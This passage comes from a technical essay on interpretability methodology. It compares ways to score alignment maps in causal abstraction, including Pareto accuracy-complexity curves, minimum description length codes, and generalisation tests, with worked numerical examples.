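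For each combination of language, representation and labelling task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes, half with a penalty on the nuclear norm and half with a limit on the rank. They also trained 50 neural probes with zero to five layers, and measured each neural probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels. The table gives the areas calculated with this memorisation measure, which they used for all three tasks. BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence, while fastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

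| Language | Parts of speech: BERT / fastText | Arc labels: BERT / fastText | Parsing: BERT / fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

On parts of speech, BERT has almost no advantage, and under the nuclear norm it falls behind fastText in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues write that fastText and one-hot codes dominate BERT in those three languages, but this can only be true of the two taken together. One-hot codes alone can't dominate BERT, because their area is smaller than BERT's in all three languages (0.84 against 0.85 in Basque, for example).

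The simplest neural probes did about as well as the most complex ones on both labelling tasks, so the curves were nearly flat. On parsing, accuracy rose with complexity, and BERT's lead widened in most languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing needs harder tasks. Their results support this for Basque, English and Finnish, but much less for Turkish, where the lead is only 0.04, and not at all for Marathi, where fastText stays slightly ahead.

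The strong showing of one-hot codes under the nuclear norm also needs some caution. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other representations fixed but trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe, and their nuclear norm covers only W. If we multiply every word vector by ten and divide W by ten, the predictions stay the same and the norm falls to a tenth. Training can therefore shift complexity into the word vectors, where the norm doesn't count it. The areas under the curves are consistent with this. On Finnish parts of speech, one-hot codes score 0.84 and fixed random word vectors 0.57 under the nuclear norm, but 0.59 and 0.62 under the memorisation measure, which does pick up the trained vectors. The complexity measure on the horizontal axis has to count everything that training adjusts.

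### Building a curve for an alignment map

To apply the method to causal abstraction, we replace the probe with an alignment map and its accuracy with IIA. We first choose a series of map families, each containing the one before. This nesting guarantees that the best achievable IIA never falls as the families get larger. Without it, the curve could dip just because a larger family lacks a useful map that the smaller one has.

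The identity map belongs to the orthogonal family, and the orthogonal family belongs to the invertible linear one. But the families that Sutter and colleagues compared do not all nest, because a one-layer RevNet cannot reproduce every rotation. Its first step replaces a with a + F(b), which can never shrink a, as a rotation usually must. A simple repair is to rotate first and then apply n reversible layers:

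φ(h) = RevNet_n(Wh)

With n = 0 layers, this is ordinary DAS. An extra layer with F and G set to zero leaves its input unchanged, so n layers can represent every map that n − 1 layers can.

Next, each family needs a position on the complexity axis, which can be its number of free parameters. For a layer of 16 neurons, the rotation has 120. If F and G each have one hidden layer of 16 units with biases, every reversible layer adds 560, so the total is 680 with one layer and 5,720 with ten. The identity map has no parameters, but there are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 neurons to swap, and searching through them is also a way of fitting the data. The parameter count omits this search, which is the same kind of gap as the one found with the trained one-hot vectors.

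Then we train several maps at each level from different random seeds and keep the best. The curve should show how accurate the best map in each family is, and an unlucky training run can understate that. Sutter and colleagues report the best of ten runs in their main comparison on hierarchical equality and the best of five when they follow different maps during training.

Keeping the best run also selects for luck. If a map's true IIA is 90%, its measured IIA on 10,000 held-out interventions has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. On 64 interventions, the number used in Dalton's study of the carry, the standard error is almost 4 points, and the best of ten equally good maps could easily look several points better than it is. Choosing the seed on one held-out set and measuring the chosen map on another fixes this. Every level should also get the same number of seeds and the same amount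 of tuning, or the families with more attempts will have an advantage.

Measured IIA may fall as map complexity increases, even though the families are nested, because a larger map can overfit or fail to train. The frontier carries the best score so far across such a dip. Showing the raw scores beside it helps, because a dip is a sign that the search is missing maps it could have found. Apart from sampling error, every measured score is therefore a lower bound on the best its family can achieve, including the roughly 50% that the identity-of-first-argument algorithm scored with a ten-layer RevNet.

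The last step is to draw the curves for two algorithms on one network, or for one algorithm on two networks. When comparing algorithms, we should use the same layer, block size and map families. We should also balance the interventions, because an algorithm whose swaps rarely change the output gets a high IIA from a map that does nothing. Comparing networks is harder if their layers differ in width. A rotation has 120 free parameters in a layer of 16 neurons and over eight million in one of 4,096, so maps with equal parameter counts aren't equally powerful. A randomly initialised copy of the same network is a natural baseline because its layers have the same widths.

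### When two curves cross

Suppose two rival hypotheses about one network, A and B, give these invented results:

| Map parameters | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 88% | 70% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 92% | 97% |

Neither dominates, since A is more accurate with the smaller maps and B with the larger ones. Which curve has the higher average depends on whether the complexity axis is logarithmic or linear. On a logarithmic axis, the two ranges are equally wide, so A averages (88 + 92)/2 = 90.0 and B averages (70 + 97)/2 = 83.5. On a linear axis, the first range covers 9,000 parameters and the second 90,000, so the second counts ten times as much. A then averages (88 + 10 × 92)/11 = 91.6, and B averages (70 + 10 × 97)/11 = 94.5.

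The winner depends on how much of the axis the smaller maps occupy. A leads by 18 points on the smaller maps and trails by 5 on the rest, so it wins whenever the smaller maps occupy more than 5/23, or about 22%, of the axis. They occupy 50% of the logarithmic axis and 9% of the linear one. If we plotted the square root of the parameter count, they would occupy 24%, and A would win narrowly, by 91.0 to 90.5. The winner also depends on where the axis ends. If we extended it to 100 million parameters and neither score changed over the added range, B would win even on the logarithmic axis, by 91.6 to 91.2.

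Dominance does not have this weakness. Let g be any increasing function, and relabel each complexity c as g(c). The points slide left or right, but they keep their order and their heights, and at each position we still compare the same two scores. If A was at least as high as B everywhere, it still is. The area, by contrast, becomes a weighted average:

area ∝ ∫ f(c) g′(c) dc

The slope g′(c) is the weight on complexity c, so choosing an axis means choosing the weights. If A dominates B, the area under A's curve is at least as large as the area under B's for any weights. If the curves cross, some axis gives A the larger area and another gives B the larger area, because we can stretch the part of the axis where either hypothesis is more accurate.

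We can also compare hypotheses by the least complexity each needs to reach a target IIA, which relabelling doesn't affect. In the example, A reaches 85% with smaller maps than B does, but only B reaches 95%. The disagreement is now concrete, but it remains because the winner depends on the target. Even dominance is guaranteed to hold only under changes that preserve the order of the maps. A measure that ranks the maps differently can reverse it, just as one-hot codes and random vectors changed places.

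When two curves cross, a report should include both curves and the point where they cross. Readers still cannot tell from them whether B's late rise comes from variables that the network stores non-linearly or from the capacity of the larger maps. The RevNet's success on hierarchical equality raised the same doubt.

### What researchers report in practice

Nobody seems to have published a method for scoring alignment maps by their full curves. The nearest practice is to vary the size of the swapped block under linear DAS. This changes the map's capacity, since choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer involves k(d − k) free parameters. Feucht and colleagues tried blocks of 1 to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays, and of 1 to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. Their main results use the best size, which was usually the largest, and an appendix gives the results for every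 size. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tried ten sizes between 2 and 32 and found that about 16 dimensions worked best for one of its variables.

In other cases, extra dimensions bring no gain. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) trained DAS with subspaces of up to 64 dimensions in fourteen models, and the median effect of the intervention in each model stayed between 0.97 and 1.01 times its value with a single dimension. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used DAS to look for a representation of whether a statement is correct. In GPT-2, its score (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.751 with one dimension, 0.762 with five and 0.735 with 32. Differences this small may be noise, and neither study measured IIA, but flat curves are useful because they show that a result does not depend on the block size the researchers chose. All these sweeps use only linear maps, though, while the dispute about capacity concerns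 nonlinear ones.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a full trade-off, but the penalty applies to the algorithm rather than the alignment map. The method assigns different inputs to different causal models, and it can assign inputs that the other models fail to explain to a trivial model with no internal structure. A hypothesis is stronger if it leaves fewer inputs to the trivial model. In two experiments with GPT-2 small, on arithmetic and Boolean logic, the combined models gave stronger hypotheses than single ones at every level of faithfulness. Because the advantage holds at every level, it would remain if strength or faithfulness were rescaled by any increasing function.

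Other recent work avoids the question by holding the map fixed. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) responds directly to Sutter and colleagues by using a map with nothing to learn. The map keeps some neurons and replaces the rest with constants or linear functions of the neurons it keeps. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten systems whose correct explanations were already known, and uses only maps built by hand. Some of its scores penalise the complexity of the explanation, but not that of the map.

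Sutter and colleagues come closest to the Pareto approach. They varied the depth and width of their RevNets and plotted IIA for trained and untrained networks, and they name the trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy as the central problem. But they give no rule for scoring it. They cite *Pareto Probing* as one of several answers to a debate that the probing literature never settled. They advise deciding case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise investigating some form of the trade-off. They say their own language-model curves incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot justify this formally.

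A common shortcut is to let training choose the point on the curve. Boundless DAS does this for the block size, which avoids the manual search that standard DAS requires, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used Boundless DAS with a penalty weight of 0.05 to find where language models distinguish two frequency bands. IIA was 1.0 in every model, with about 29 of 512 dimensions in the smallest and about 12 of 2,048 in the largest. In general, such training minimises

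loss + λ × complexity

and settles where a little more complexity would reduce the loss by only λ per unit. A different λ gives a different point. Running through many values traces much of the frontier, and Pimentel and colleagues did this for the nuclear norm with values from about 0.001 to 8. It can still miss maps that lie in a dent in the curve, because for any λ some simpler or more accurate map has a lower total. With a single value of λ, the researcher has already decided how much accuracy a unit of complexity is worth.

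## The case for pricing maps in parameters or bits

When two accuracy-complexity curves cross, they give no overall winner. To rank the hypotheses anyway, researchers have to express accuracy and complexity in one currency and add them. The simplest way is a penalised score:

score = IIA − λ × complexity

Suppose one map has 1,000 parameters and an IIA of 90%, and another has 100,000 parameters and an IIA of 99%. The larger map gains 9 points for 99,000 extra parameters, or one point per 11,000 parameters. If λ is above that rate, the smaller map ranks higher, and if λ is below it, the larger map does. λ therefore sets how much IIA each extra parameter must add, and neither the network nor the algorithm determines its value. Pimentel and colleagues could try many values because they wanted a whole frontier, but ranking the maps requires choosing a single value.

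The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, seems to remove the need to choose λ. It prefers the explanation that lets us state both the explanation and the data in the fewest bits. We use bits both to describe the explanation and to correct its errors, so complexity and error are measured in the same unit and count equally.

### Three ways to send a model

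Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, brought the principle to probing. They imagine that Alice has a network's activations x and the correct labels y, such as parts of speech, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, an ideal code sends that label in −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. For n labels, the cost is

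L_data = − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the cross-entropy loss that researchers already train probes on, measured in bits. Without a probe, Alice can use a uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible labels.

Bob doesn't start with the probe, however, so Alice has to convey that too. In a two-part code, she sends the parameters θ and then the labels:

L_two-part = L_param(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

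To work out the cost of the parameters, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior α, which says how likely each value is, and on a precision ε for rounding. With m parameters,

L_param(θ) = − log₂(α(θ) εᵐ)

If each parameter is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and is rounded to steps of 1/128, it has 256 possible values and takes 8 bits to encode. Using this precision for every parameter wastes bits in neural networks, where many parameters can change a lot without affecting the predictions.

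The variational code reduces the waste by sending a distribution β over parameter values in place of exact ones:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β departs from the prior. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when we draw θ from β. Suppose the prior and β are both bell curves around zero, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1. A parameter then adds nothing to the first term if its standard deviation under β is also 1, and about 5.9 bits if it is 0.01. Training minimises the sum, so it makes a parameter more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the first term.

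In an online code, also called a prequential code, Alice never sends the parameters. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random seed and the training procedure. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. They each train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far and continue in the same way, for S − 1 further blocks:

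L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

Here θᵢ is the probe after training on the first tᵢ labels. The code is short if the probe learns from few examples. Voita (2020) explains in *mdl probes* that we can still calculate a codelength for the model. We take the probe trained on all the data, calculate how many bits the labels would have required if Bob had known that probe from the beginning, and subtract this from L_online.

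It is less obvious that this difference measures the length of a model, since Alice never sent one. Blier and Ollivier argued in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) that it must contain the model, because Bob ends up with both the labels and the trained network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this intuition by proving that a difference of this kind is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That length is relative to the parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce on the same inputs, so a network with millions of parameters can have a short description if the algorithm is likely to produce it.

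### The experiments on ELMo

Voita and Titov wanted to fix a known fault of probe accuracy. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang had introduced control tasks, which give each word a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence. A network has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe has to memorise them, yet probes often score well. Hewitt and Liang tuned the probe until the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task was large. Voita and Titov hoped description length would show the gap without tuning.

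The experiment used ELMo and 950,028 training labels from 45 parts of speech. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 of ELMo gives each word a fixed vector, while the vectors in layers 1 and 2 depend on the sentence. Each table cell lists the real task first and the control task second.

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
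| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the control task's random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took more bits. Most of the extra bits went to describing the probe. The variational method removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save, and at layer 0 it cut the two hidden layers to 33 and 49 neurons for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the control task. Voita and Titov write that codes for the control task are at least twice as long. They are between five and seven times as long at layers 1 and 2, but only 1.6 or 1.7 times as long at layer 0.

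Code length also distinguished layers that accuracy could not. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), but the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart for all five seeds. Voita and Titov then repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of the ten, while both codes were shorter for the real task every time. The real task's code length barely changed, from 159 to 163 kilobits under the variational code. The control task's varied much more, and at layer 1 it ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits under the online code. The size of the gap between the tasks therefore depended on the probe, although their order was stable.

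A further experiment compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. Over seven tasks, the trained model nearly always gave shorter codes. For labelling phrases from layer 1, the online code took 570 kilobits with the trained model and 1,081 with the random one, and accuracy was 86.4% and 77.6%. The one exception was in coreference, where the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing. At layer 2, the variational code took 56.8 kilobits with the trained model and 54.3 with the random one, although the online code took 55 with the trained model and 65 with the random one.

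That exception matters because Voita and Titov offer the agreement between their codes as evidence that both are reliable. The codes also disagree, though by small margins, about whether layer 1 or layer 2 is better for named entities and for relations between words. Blier and Ollivier had found a much larger gap on images, where variational codes compressed poorly and online codes compressed well. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused this gap. Both codes remain in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as the two standard ways to compute code lengths for deep networks.

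### Encoding an algorithm's answers

For causal abstraction, the labels to send are the algorithm's outputs under interchange interventions. Bob has the network and a list of interventions, each with its base, its source and the variable to swap. He can't have the algorithm as well, or he could run it and would need no map. Alice sends the map φ and then the outputs y*:

L(φ) = L_map(φ) − Σ log₂ p(y*ᵢ | baseᵢ, swapᵢ made through φ)

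The second term is the loss that DAS minimises, converted into bits. DAS therefore already minimises one of the two terms in the description length, but it omits the first, the number of bits needed to describe the map. Sutter and colleagues mention MDL probes as one answer that came out of the probing debate, but score their own maps by IIA.

One difference from probing needs attention. A probe learns how confident to be, whereas the network under study is frozen. Suppose it gives 99.9% probability to its answer on every intervention and is wrong on 10% of them. Each error then costs about 10 bits, and the average is 0.998 bits per intervention. For an algorithm with two possible outputs, that is no better than sending the answers with no network at all. IIA ignores confidence and would still be 90%. To keep the two measures in step, Alice can send only the network's top answers and a list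 of its mistakes. With an error rate e, the list costs

H(e) = − e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per intervention, which is 0.469 for an error rate of 10%.

In the hierarchical equality task, a rotation of a 16-neuron layer has 120 parameters and takes 960 bits to encode at 8 bits each. A ten-layer RevNet with 5,600 parameters takes 44,800 bits. When Sutter and colleagues trained a RevNet to fit the identity-of-first-argument algorithm on 1,000 interventions, it memorised them. Sending the answers directly takes 1,000 bits, so a two-part code would reject the RevNet. An online code would also reject it, because a map that has memorised one block of interventions predicts the next no better than chance.

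With the full set of 1,280,000 training interventions, the charge for the same RevNet is only 0.035 bits per intervention, which is almost negligible, although the charge looks prohibitive on a small set. The RevNet saves more bits than it is charged once its IIA passes about 61%.

### How the number of pairs decides the winner

Take the two maps from the beginning of this section, for an algorithm with two possible outputs, and again charge 8 bits for each parameter. The smaller map costs 8,000 bits, plus 0.469 bits for each base-source pair. The larger map costs 800,000 bits, plus 0.081 bits for each pair. They cost the same when

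8,000 + 0.469n = 800,000 + 0.081n

which gives n ≈ 2.04 million. The table assumes that both maps keep the same accuracy however many pairs we generate.

| Pairs | No map (bits) | 1,000 parameters (bits) | 100,000 parameters (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,700 | 800,800 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 54,900 | 808,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 477,000 | 880,800 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 4,698,000 | 1,607,900 |

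With 10,000 pairs, neither map is worth sending. The smaller map becomes worth sending at about 15,000 pairs and remains the best choice up to 2.04 million, after which the larger map is better.

In most uses of MDL, this dependence on n is reasonable. Astronomers have the observations they have, and more observations can justify a more complicated theory. Here the experimenter makes the data by running a program, and can make ten million pairs as easily as one million. Dividing the total by n shows what has happened to the exchange rate:

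bits per pair = H(e) + (8/n) × number of parameters

The λ that description length was meant to remove is still there, and it equals 8/n. Whoever chooses the number of pairs chooses λ.

Using every possible pair would remove the experimenter's choice of how many to use, but the result would then depend on the number of possible inputs. With three shapes, the task has 81 inputs and 544,563 possible interventions on L, on R or on both. That is below the threshold of 2.04 million, so the smaller map wins. With a fourth shape, there are 256 inputs and almost 17 million interventions, so the larger map wins if the accuracies stay the same. It would be odd for an extra shape to change which account of the network we should believe. For text or real-valued inputs, the number of possible pairs has no limit. As the number of pairs grows, the penalty per pair for any fixed map shrinks towards zero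 and only accuracy counts, which is what made unrestricted maps uninformative.

Counting inputs is more attractive than counting pairs. A thousand inputs give a million ordered pairs, but these aren't a million independent pieces of evidence, because each hidden state appears in about two thousand of them. A charge based on the number of inputs would be much harder to dilute, though the experimenter can usually generate more inputs too.

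Researchers could also agree on a standard number of pairs, such as one million. This would make studies comparable, and I think it is better than leaving n unstated, but it would still set λ by convention. Alternatively, they could report the break-even point and let readers judge which map is better. A statement such as "The larger map wins beyond 2.04 million pairs" is precise, and it holds however many pairs the experimenter ran, as long as there were enough to measure both accuracies.

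### Fixing the accuracy instead

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raised the same problem for probes in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, with an extreme example. Each input is a string of d bits, and its label says whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. One representation is the label with some random errors. A probe can use it immediately but never gets past a fixed accuracy. Another representation is the raw string, which looks useless until the probe has trained on about d examples. The probe can then work out the positions and make no more mistakes. An online code is shorter with the noisy label when the dataset has far fewer than d examples, and shorter with the raw string when it has far more.

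They suggest that the researcher should fix a tolerance ε, the loss at which a task counts as solved, and measure the cost of getting there. If L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, their surplus description length is

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over all i

and their ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples at which the loss is no higher than ε. Once the loss stays below ε, extra examples add nothing to either measure. An ordinary online code, by contrast, grows for ever if the labels are not perfectly predictable.

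We can apply the same idea to alignment maps measured in parameters. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits per pair, which corresponds to an IIA of about 98.7%, only the map with 100,000 parameters qualifies. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, both maps qualify and we choose the smaller one. The number of pairs now affects the result only through sampling error. The researcher still has to choose how faithful an explanation should be, but readers can judge that choice more easily than a penalty of 8/n. The drawback is that the score can no longer rank some hypotheses against each other, because it ignores any accuracy beyond what the tolerance requires.

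Surplus description length also changes what we charge for. It measures how many interventions a training procedure needs to find a good map, and a large map can be quick to learn. Suppose that, while the map with 100,000 parameters is being trained, encoding the answers takes 1 bit per pair for the first 1,000 pairs, 0.5 bits for the next 9,000 and 0.15 bits for the next 90,000. The online code is then 19,000 bits long. If Bob had known the final map from the beginning, the answers would have taken about 8,100 bits, so the charge for the map is about 10,900 bits, compared with 800,000 bits for listing its parameters.

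### Compositional description length

Two proposals from 2026 also use a threshold, though neither is about alignment maps in the first place. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat an explanation of a network as a diagram of components joined by wires, together with a method for putting each component into human terms. The compositional description length of the explanation is

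L = L_rep + L_int

The structural part, L_rep, is the length of the wiring diagram plus the length of each component's function. The interpretive part, L_int, is the length of the method that translates components into concepts a person understands. Gauderis and colleagues regard L_rep as objective and L_int as dependent on the interpreter.

A linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 features illustrates the structural part. Each parameter adds 8 bits to the description, and each component or wire adds 16. A single matrix from all 64 features to the four possible answers has 256 parameters, for a total of 2,096 bits. A second design passes 32 of the features through a narrow layer that feeds both an animal component and a colour component, and sends the other 32 straight to the colour component. This takes 1,824 bits. The colour component doesn't need the narrow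 layer, and removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits. This final description is the shortest and also shows that the network handles animals and colours separately.

A shorter structure can still be harder to understand, for example when restructuring a network replaces components that could be aligned by a linear map with components that need a non-linear one. Under the parsimony criterion, restructuring improves the explanation only if L_rep falls by at least as much as L_int rises.

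Gauderis and colleagues do not add the bits needed to encode errors to this total, although standard MDL would. MDL balances fit against complexity because noisy data make it hard to know what a perfect fit would be. A trained network is fully known, so they look for the least complex explanation that is faithful enough. The total does not depend on the number of test cases, and researchers can measure faithfulness on interventions as well as on ordinary inputs.

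Whether an alignment map counts towards L_rep or L_int depends on how we draw the diagram. If the components are the network's own layers, L_rep is the same for every map, and φ falls entirely under L_int because it translates activations into variables with a meaning. Gauderis and colleagues give no worked calculation of L_int. If we instead draw φ and φ⁻¹ as components, their parameters count towards L_rep. At 8 bits per parameter, and assuming the inverse reuses the same parameters, the map with 1,000 parameters adds at least 8,000 bits and the one with 100,000 adds at least 800,000.

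This second option suggests a stricter test than simply charging for the map's complexity. Because φ⁻¹ undoes φ, inserting both only lengthens the description unless the new coordinates let us shorten another part of it. A map that really separates L from R might let us split the surrounding layers into smaller components, as happened with animals and colours. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is unlikely to allow this, because each of its coordinates encodes the entire input. No one seems to have tried this test on a trained network, and a real alignment could also fail it if the saving were smaller than the length added by φ.

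### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, start from a different question: how much does a language model still have to learn after pretraining? Pimentel and Titov, who worked on the probing methods above, are among their co-authors. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches it, and they define a conditional version for programs that can use a model's weights θ at no charge:

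C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

No procedure can compute this minimum in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues look for short programs and report upper bounds. They count the bits in a Python script and in any data or parameters it contains, but not those in Python's libraries. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and retrain the model when they run, and some contain the weights of a small add-on to the network.

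The programs can be short. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, accuracy levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits helped little, although that training had included examples for the benchmark.

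Prompts were the best type of program at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and lists of weights only at the longest. Listing parameters, as a two-part code does, is therefore often a poor way to describe a trained system.

To measure an alignment map's complexity this way, we have to define the task carefully. If the task is to produce the algorithm's answers, the shortest program runs the algorithm without using the network. The program should therefore output a map and be scored by that map's IIA on the network. It could list the map's parameters, each of which would add to its length. But it could instead contain the algorithm, generate its own interventions and run DAS from a fixed random seed. DAS is available in a Python library, so most of the code would not count toward the program's length. The program would probably take a few kilobytes, and the versions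 for 1,000 and 100,000 parameters would differ only in the few characters that set the map's size.

A penalty on program length would be small even for the map from the proof, which makes every algorithm fit. For the task with three shapes, that map's table has 531,360 entries for mixtures, but a short program could rebuild them by search instead of storing them.

Such a program is shorter but needs more computation. Whitney and colleagues make a similar complaint about mutual information because, by that measure, an intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plan no matter how long it would take to decipher. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that measures designed for observers with limited computing power might improve on ordinary description length. A penalty for running time would make the table's total penalty high again, but researchers would then have to decide how many bits to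 add for each step of computation.

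## The case for testing generalisation instead of counting complexity

We could test what a map predicts instead of counting its parameters or measuring its description length, which only tell us how much it takes to specify the map. On this view, we distrust complex maps because they can memorise the interventions we train them on, so complexity is only a warning sign. A complex map needs no further penalty if it predicts the effects of interventions unlike those in its training data, and even a map with few parameters explains little if it can't.

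### Admitting every map

Geiger, Harding and Icard make the philosophical argument for putting generalisation first. They say that a network implements an algorithm, relative to a class of permitted maps, if some map in the class makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The class could contain only linear maps or every invertible map, and they are inclined to accept any class.

This invites an old objection, made by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if all we require is some mapping between their states. Many philosophers expected causal requirements to block this conclusion. David Chalmers, for example, required the parts of a computation to correspond to parts of the object with matching causal relations. Causal abstraction imposes such requirements, but Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that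 unrestricted maps can meet them for any algorithm that solves the network's task. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

They accept its conclusion but deny that it does much harm. In their view, a causal explanation should let us control a system and work out what would happen if things were different. Even the contrived map in the proof does this for every question we can answer with the algorithm, and it lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. To reject the map as unnatural, we would need some requirement beyond control. They therefore count the map as an implementation but deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

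One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality with two internal variables. D holds the left equality, (x1 = x2). E holds the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and then outputs. Nothing uses D. Now take the map

φ(D, E) = (D, [D = E])

where [D = E] is True if D and E have the same value. The final answer is True exactly when the two equalities match, so comparing it with the left equality gives the right one. If we swap in D from a source and apply φ⁻¹, E becomes the answer for the source's left pair and the base's right pair. The circuit therefore passes every interchange intervention for the algorithm with both equalities, although it never computes the right equality separately. The map is a single logic gate, so a charge for complexity would barely affect it.

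Geiger, Harding and Icard think we hesitate to credit this circuit with the algorithm because we want explanations to cover more than the cases we have observed. We see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, we may want to know how further training will change it, and most tasks have no complete list of instances. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If she can't, the variable we found for the second pair represents sameness of faces at best.

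They argue that a map supports such predictions only if its variables are close to the ones the system itself uses. This may partly justify restricting maps to linear ones, but they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks, and they don't specify it. They still value simplicity, because both people and neural networks seem to generalise in ways that favour short descriptions. But they mainly mean the simplicity of the algorithm, whereas the penalties in the previous section apply to the map.

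Their most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Jing Huang and co-authors, which used causal variables to predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The study supports the link between causal variables and prediction, but because it used only linear maps, it can't show that a generalisation test makes the linear limit unnecessary.

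The circuit with the unused variable shows how much the test depends on which new inputs we try. Because nothing uses D, D could be wrong on arrows while E stayed right. Swaps through φ would then fail on inputs that the circuit answers correctly, which would show that the map is wrong. But if D is right on every input we try, the map will pass every test.

### New sentences and new names

Sutter and colleagues tested generalisation on indirect object identification, where a language model reads that one of two people gave something to the other and has to name the recipient. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

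In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared no sentences but could share names. With this split, a RevNet reached near-perfect IIA on the language model Pythia-410m, even when the model's weights were still random. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the experiment at layer 12 with different names in the two sets. They could no longer find an alignment on the untrained model, even with a RevNet. On the trained model, the RevNet still had perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was "reasonably high". They plot the scores but don't give the exact values in the text.

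In their main discussion, they say only that the learned map fails when the names differ, without mentioning that this happened only on the untrained model. This matters because failure on both models would suggest that non-linear maps merely memorise names. Instead, changing the names separated the trained model from the untrained one without any limit on complexity. The result also gave no reason to prefer linear maps, since the RevNet did better than the linear map on the trained model.

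An ordinary held-out test is much weaker. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their learned maps generalise to unseen data drawn in the same way as the training data, and they leave open why. In the hierarchical equality task, for example, the RevNet reached near-perfect IIA with both equalities on test interventions whose objects it had never seen.

Another of their experiments shows what such a test can miss. The task has six objects, and the correct output is

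((x1 = x2) and (x3 = x4)) or ((x3 = x4) and (x5 = x6))

The "And-Or-And" algorithm stores the result of each "and". The "And-Or" algorithm stores whether x3 equals x4, and whether at least one of the other two pairs matches. Sutter and colleagues trained a network so that swapping particular neurons in its second layer had the effects And-Or predicts. With linear maps at that layer, IIA was perfect for And-Or and about 0.65 for And-Or-And. With RevNets, it was perfect for both. When they trained a network to follow And-Or-And instead, IIA for And-Or was about 0.75 with linear maps, and RevNets again removed almost all of the difference between the two algorithms.

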